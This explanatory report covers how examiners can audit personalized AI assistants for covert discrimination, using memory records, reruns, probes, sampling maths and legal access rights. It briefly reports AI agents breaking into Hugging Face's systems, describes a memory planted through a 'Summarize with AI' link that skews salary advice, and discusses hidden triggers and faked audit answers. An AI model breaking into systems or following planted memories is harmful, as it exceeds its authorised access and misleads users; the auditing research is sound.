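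Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences while preserving overall quality, and that the models still adapted their answers when race or gender mattered. This makes training more promising than deletion for people who want some personalization. But equal average scores don't guarantee equal advice, since two answers that differ only by $5,000 in salary might score the same. The method would also leave the childcare deduction in place, because both prompts in a pair would mention childcare.

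Developers can also change a model's activations while it answers. Yan and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between conversations with and without an identity cue, then removed that component during the answer. If *a* is the model's activation and *d* the direction of the difference, scaled to length 1, the model continues with

*a* − (*a* · *d*)*d*.

In tests on three small models, this method reduced the cue's influence on film recommendations at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. The models largely kept their general abilities. However, removing one trait's influence without affecting another worked only for some models and traits.

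Neplenbroek and colleagues reported less encouraging results in a 2025 study. When they tried to push models' activations towards having no information about the user, some answers mentioned the stereotyped group more often. Pushing the activations towards the user's stated identity was much more effective, so correcting a wrong assumption may be easier than preventing one.

A plain instruction is the easiest option, but the one that Neplenbroek and colleagues tried in 2026 helped only with political questions. The number of significant differences between groups fell from 16 to 9 for those questions but stayed at 18 for salary questions, where the average gap between the most distant groups went from $334 to $336.

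### The data needed to detect bias

A model cannot directly use a trait that it neither receives nor infers, which protects against disparate treatment. But deleting the trait can make disparate impact harder to find. A company with no record of its users' gender could still test its salary assistant and discover that mentioning childcare lowers the suggested salary by $5,000, but it could not calculate from its own records that women lose $3,000 more than men on average.

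Examiners can still have access to a trait that is withheld from the assistant. Dwork and colleagues point out that their approach can detect unfairness using data that the system never receives. A company could ask volunteers for their gender, store the replies where the assistant cannot access them, and compare the advice that women and men get. The company would then have to protect sensitive data that it would not hold under a strict policy of never storing such traits.

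## Proposals to make personalization open to inspection

A company can make personalization auditable instead of withholding traits from the assistant. The assistant uses the information it has about a user, and a record lets the user or an outside examiner check what information it used and what that information changed in the answer.

### What the record has to contain

To explain why two people got different answers to the same question, an examiner needs:

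- the profile text, meaning every memory and profile field that the model received
- the system prompt, including the parts the developer wrote
- the exact model version and its settings
- the origin of each memory, such as a chat, a file or a web page
- the ability to rerun the request with any of this text removed

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what AI agents do, recommends logging the query, the memories retrieved for it, where those memories came from, whether they are still valid, and which answers or later memories they influenced.

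A product has to record a memory's origin when saving it. Otherwise, an examiner is left with "after-the-fact guessing" about which memory caused a behaviour, according to another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026). Memory systems differ in what they record. *Beyond Recall* (2026) found that one commercial system, Zep, links every stored fact to the conversations that produced it. Mem0 keeps timestamps, and Letta keeps a history of edits. ChatGPT's newer memory is harder to trace because a single statement about a user can draw on many conversations.

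Rerunning a request without a memory shows whether that memory affected the answer. In *ConMem* (2026), a model compares answers given with and without a memory and labels the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. The model does not compare the quality of the two answers, so an examiner looking for discrimination would have to add that comparison.

### Following one complaint

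Suppose that Maria uses a careers assistant that a recruitment firm has built on another company's model. She asks what salary to request and gets $92,000. Daniel, who has the same job offer and experience, gets $100,000. Maria complains, and an examiner opens the record of her request. (The people and figures are invented.)

The record contains two memories. One states that Maria has two children, which she mentioned in a chat in March. The other states that she prefers modest salary requests, and it came from a "Summarize with AI" link on a website. In its system prompt, the firm tells the model to steer parents towards flexible hours rather than higher pay.

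The examiner reruns the request many times on the same model version, making one more change at each step:

| Version of the request | Average salary suggested |
|---|---|
| As recorded | $92,000 |
| Planted memory removed | $96,000 |
| Firm's instruction also removed | $99,000 |
| Maria's name and pronouns also changed to a man's | $100,000 |

In this example, tampering accounts for $4,000 of the gap, the operator for $3,000 and training for $1,000. The last step points to training because the user's gender is the only remaining difference, and no instruction mentions it.

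These shares can depend on the order of the steps. For example, the firm's instruction might do nothing unless the profile mentions children, or the planted memory might have more effect on women. The examiner should therefore test all eight combinations of the three changes. If the suggested salaries vary with a standard deviation of $5,000, the examiner needs about 25 answers per version to detect the $4,000 effect and about 400 to detect the $1,000 effect.

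Even a complete record cannot show whether the difference that came from training was accidental or planted by someone. To determine that, the examiner would need the developer's training data or earlier versions of the model, which OpenAI used to trace stereotypes in its study of names. The record has to note that the link, not Maria, filled in the message box, and it has to cover any software that acts before the model, such as a filter that removes well-paid jobs from the list the model receives.

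The developer also has to keep the old model available. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default model. An examiner who tested an April complaint on the new default might find no difference simply because the model had changed.

### What current products show

OpenAI began adding memory sources to all ChatGPT consumer plans on 5 May 2026, according to Devicebase's copy of the release note, *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026). Below a personalized answer, users may see the chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it. They can open a source, correct it or mark it as not relevant.

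This is useful but falls well short of the record in Maria's case. OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, and VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* points out that it could conflict with the logs that businesses already keep. The list also shows only what went into an answer, not how the answer would have differed without that information. And OpenAI leaves the memory sources out when a user shares a conversation through a link, so if a tenant sent a suspicious chat to a fair-housing charity this way, the charity would not see which memories were listed for the answer.

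Google's products have similar features. Woodward wrote that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the information it used from connected apps. In AI Mode, a version of Google Search that writes answers, icons show which app an answer drew on, and users can tap them to see the source, according to PPC Land's *Google's AI now shows which of your apps it reads*. Claude's settings show users their memory "exactly how Claude sees it", according to Anthropic's *Importing and exporting your memory from Claude*. This view is closer to the profile text an examiner needs, but it doesn't record what Claude used in a particular answer.

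All three assistants let users ask a question again without using saved memories, but the comparison is imperfect. Even in an unpersonalized temporary chat, ChatGPT may still use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations. According to Anthropic, a Claude chat with memory turned off stays in the user's history, and Claude can find it later when searching past chats. Repeating a question many times could therefore affect the answers in later chats. Testing the effect of one particular memory is harder. In ChatGPT, the user would have to delete the fact everywhere it is stored, which would also destroy the evidence that it was stored.

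### Answers from 800 real accounts

Most researchers test a model without any user history. To find out how well such tests reflect what people see, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. The participants were split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They logged in to their own accounts, pasted 13 questions into new chats and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the questions repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without a user account.

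Nine of the questions asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or credit cards. For all nine, the answers varied more between real accounts than between repeated requests without an account. When asked which companies the user might like, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without an account but 35% in real accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

The researchers took the other four questions from standard tests of knowledge and ethics, choosing ones whose answers already varied without an account. On one biology question, participants between them received all four possible answers, including some that never appeared in the ordinary test.

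The researchers also simulated users by placing either a stranger's old conversations or a short invented profile before 514 exam questions. When given old conversations, GPT-4o mini answered 23% of the questions in at least one way that had not appeared in ten ordinary runs, and Gemini did so for 25%. With profiles, the figures were 13% for GPT-4o mini and 22% for Gemini. Some of these new answers would probably have appeared in another ten ordinary runs.

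This is good evidence that a test without an account can give a misleading picture of the product. It is weaker evidence about memory, because an app also adds its own system prompt and may know the user's location. People with different tastes should get different film recommendations, so greater variety is not in itself worse treatment. The study does not show whether any group got worse answers. It had about 100 people per group for each assistant, so it could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more between two groups on a yes-or-no outcome.

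The method is also difficult to carry out. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, only half finished. Some did not want to create or log in to an account, and others found the chatbot too slow. The researchers checked 50 of the chat links that participants submitted. They could use 32, and 27 of those contained the right question and answer in a fresh chat. Wang and colleagues call on companies to give researchers anonymized profiles, or synthetic ones that resemble those of real users, and to explain how personalization works.

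### A dashboard for the model's guesses

A record of saved memories leaves out what the model infers about the user during the conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chat window that displays the model's apparent inferences about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can also change an inference and see how the answer changes.

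The dashboard, TalkTuner, runs on the open model Llama 2 Chat 13B. It reads each trait from the model's activations with a probe. If *x* is the list of activations and *θ* a list of learned weights, a probe calculates

*p* = σ(*θ* · *x*),

where σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The dashboard displays this as a percentage. When a user changes a guess, the software pushes the activations in the direction associated with the new value.

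The researchers trained the probes on 13,900 conversations in which a language model played a user with a given trait. On conversations held back from training, the probes identified age correctly 98% of the time, gender 94%, education 96% and socioeconomic status 97%.

Changing the chatbot's guess about a user could affect its answers in surprising ways. When the researchers set the user's status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. In the user study, a participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days after he lowered the status setting. A woman who set her gender to male got what she considered better answers. She said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

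In that study, nineteen people asked for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six messages, the dashboard guessed age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time on average. Over all messages, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants rated their desire to see the guesses 6.1 out of 7, but seven worried about privacy and five found the display uncomfortable.

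The 78% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a dashboard that always displayed "adult, female, college-educated" would probably have been right 86% of the time. All 19 participants had degrees, 11 were women, and probably all were between 18 and 64, which the dashboard treats as a single age group.

Later work also casts doubt on what the probes' accuracy shows. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple program on the same role-played conversations, using only the words and letter combinations in the text. It identified the four traits 92% to 98% of the time, about as well as the probes. Because the traits are obvious from the wording, the probes' high scores do not show that Llama forms a picture of its user. Garg adds that they do not prove that it doesn't, either. The changed answers are separate evidence that the model can respond to such a trait, but not that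 it was doing so before anyone adjusted it.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to read a model's beliefs about the user rather than the user's true traits. They asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about the users in real conversations, then trained a program to recover the models' answers from their activations. The program scored 0.66 to 0.68 on real conversations, where 1 is perfect. Probes trained on explicit statements of identity scored at least 0.98 on similar statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations, so a dashboard that works in a demonstration could fail in ordinary use.

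The new method also gave better control. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed the model's stated inference about the chosen trait in 78% of tests, compared with 21% for a standard method. But it changed inferences about other traits 37% of the time. A user who corrected their gender might unknowingly change the model's inferences about their education or income.

Only the companies could add such tools to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing interfaces of this kind and finds that most serve expert auditors and few serve ordinary users. For now, a dashboard is more useful for deciding what to test than for proving what the model used. If it displays "low income", an examiner can rerun the request with a stated high income and see whether the advice improves.

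### How many conversations an examiner needs

A record helps after someone complains, but covert discrimination often produces no complaint. An examiner can look for it in a random sample of conversations, but rare harms require very large samples. To compare harm rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in two groups, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of conversations needed from each group is about

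*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For harmful-answer rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, this gives about 23,500 conversations per group. The examiner would expect roughly 24 harmful answers in one group and 47 in the other.

That assumes the examiner recognizes every harmful answer and never flags a harmless one. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in both groups, the examiner has to distinguish flag rates of about 1.1% and 1.2%, which takes about 180,000 conversations per group. A company with millions of users could collect that many, but an outside charity could not.

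The numbers fall quickly if the examiner chooses requests that are more likely to go wrong:

| Harm rates in the two groups | Conversations needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

Random sampling works even less well for a trigger. Suppose that one user in 10,000 has the profile detail that switches on the worse treatment, and the examiner draws one conversation from each of 10,000 random users. The probability that none of them has the detail is

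(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

If a trigger affects one user in 10,000, an examiner who reads a random sample of 10,000 conversations would miss it 37% of the time. The examiner would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one affected user, and a single strange answer among that many would be easy to overlook. If the trigger also requires a question on a subject that comes up in one conversation in 100, a random sample of 10,000 will miss it 99% of the time.

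An examiner who writes the profile can put the suspected detail in every test conversation. In Maria's case, 25 answers per version were enough to detect the planted memory. However, the examiner must first suspect the right detail. Examiners can find candidates through complaints, memory sources and the methods for finding hidden triggers, and a framework such as Situated Interaction Auditing can help them design the test. Random samples are still useful for estimating how common a known problem is.

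### When the company supplies the evidence

An examiner who relies on a company's records has to trust that they are complete. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes how a company with an unfair system could give an auditor a selection of its data in which the unfairness does not appear. The paper proposes that a supervisory authority with access to the full data check whether the selection was representative. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) goes further by relying only on the answers that auditors collect and disregarding everything a platform reports about itself.

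Collected answers can reveal a gap, but they cannot show whether a system prompt or the model's training caused it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured which kinds of access help with which auditing tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They built 1,650 small prediction programs and estimated how differently each treated two groups. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 generally reduced the error in these estimates by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to a program's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

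The result was very different in a test of whether an auditor could spot a faked answer. A dishonest developer reported the program's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the reported predictions did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Detection improved as the auditor saw more of the program's internal calculations, because these are harder to fake consistently.

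The programs in both tests had only five inputs, so the results don't carry over directly to chatbots. But the general lesson applies to Maria's case. An outside group doesn't need to see inside the model to measure whether women get lower salary figures. If the company might change its behaviour during an audit, the group needs deeper access, or at least answers that real users saved before the audit began.

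### Privacy, confidential prompts and unread records

A log of what an assistant knew about someone in every conversation would tempt hackers, and police or a spouse might want it too. The log would mostly duplicate information the product already stores, but it could also preserve facts the user has since deleted. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues note in *Personalization in Practice* that personalization already raises privacy concerns because it requires so much data.

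This is a good reason not to keep full records of every conversation indefinitely. A company could instead let users download the record of an answer, while the company keeps only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If a user complains, the examiner can check the user's copy against the fingerprint. The company would hold no readable profile in the log, though users would have to save the record before the company deleted it. To compare groups, an examiner can use invented profiles or volunteers, without logs of other people's chats.

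Companies also guard their system prompts. Neumann and colleagues describe a prompt that Microsoft suggests to business customers, which tells the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". They add that several companies may each contribute instructions without seeing the others' parts, so perhaps nobody knows the whole text. They want audits to include system prompts. A prompt may contain trade secrets, but a company could still show it to an examiner who has promised confidentiality. The company could also let the examiner run tests with and without its instructions and see only the answers.

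Most people will not read records. Huang and colleagues report that earlier tools for explaining AI decisions often did little to stop people from relying on the AI too much. Explanations worked better when users asked for them or when something unexpected had happened. This suggests making the record easy to find after a surprising answer instead of displaying it all the time. A record can still be valuable if hardly anyone reads it, because one complaint can lead an examiner to an instruction that affects thousands of users. But a person who gets a plausible answer has no reason to check the record, so records cannot replace regular testing.

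### What access the law provides

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search feature, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI will soon have to submit ChatGPT to an independent audit at least once a year, share data with regulators, and give approved researchers access to study systemic risks. Under the Act, these risks include harm to the right to non-discrimination.

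ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to receive this designation, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. It is too early to know whether researchers will get what they need to test memory. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins its supervision. Being able to rerun requests with different profiles would help researchers test memory much more than, for example, data on how often ChatGPT shows certain sources.

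Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, explain that the GDPR requires personal information to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected. California's privacy law also gives people a right to correction, and it treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information. Maria could use these laws to challenge the false memory about her salary preferences. They would help less with the firm's instruction to steer parents away from higher pay, which is not information about her, or with the answers that men received.

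US law does less to help outside examiners. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. Under that definition, developers would not have to report unequal salary advice. Some bills in Congress would require audits of leading AI companies.

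Without such a requirement, companies largely decide what outsiders can examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Being able to query the model would be even more important for someone investigating a complaint like Maria's, because the reruns separate the possible causes.

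A person who sues for discrimination in the United States can ask the court to order the company to hand over its system prompts and logs. The company can hand over only the records it still has, and OpenAI keeps logs of deleted saved memories for 30 days at most.
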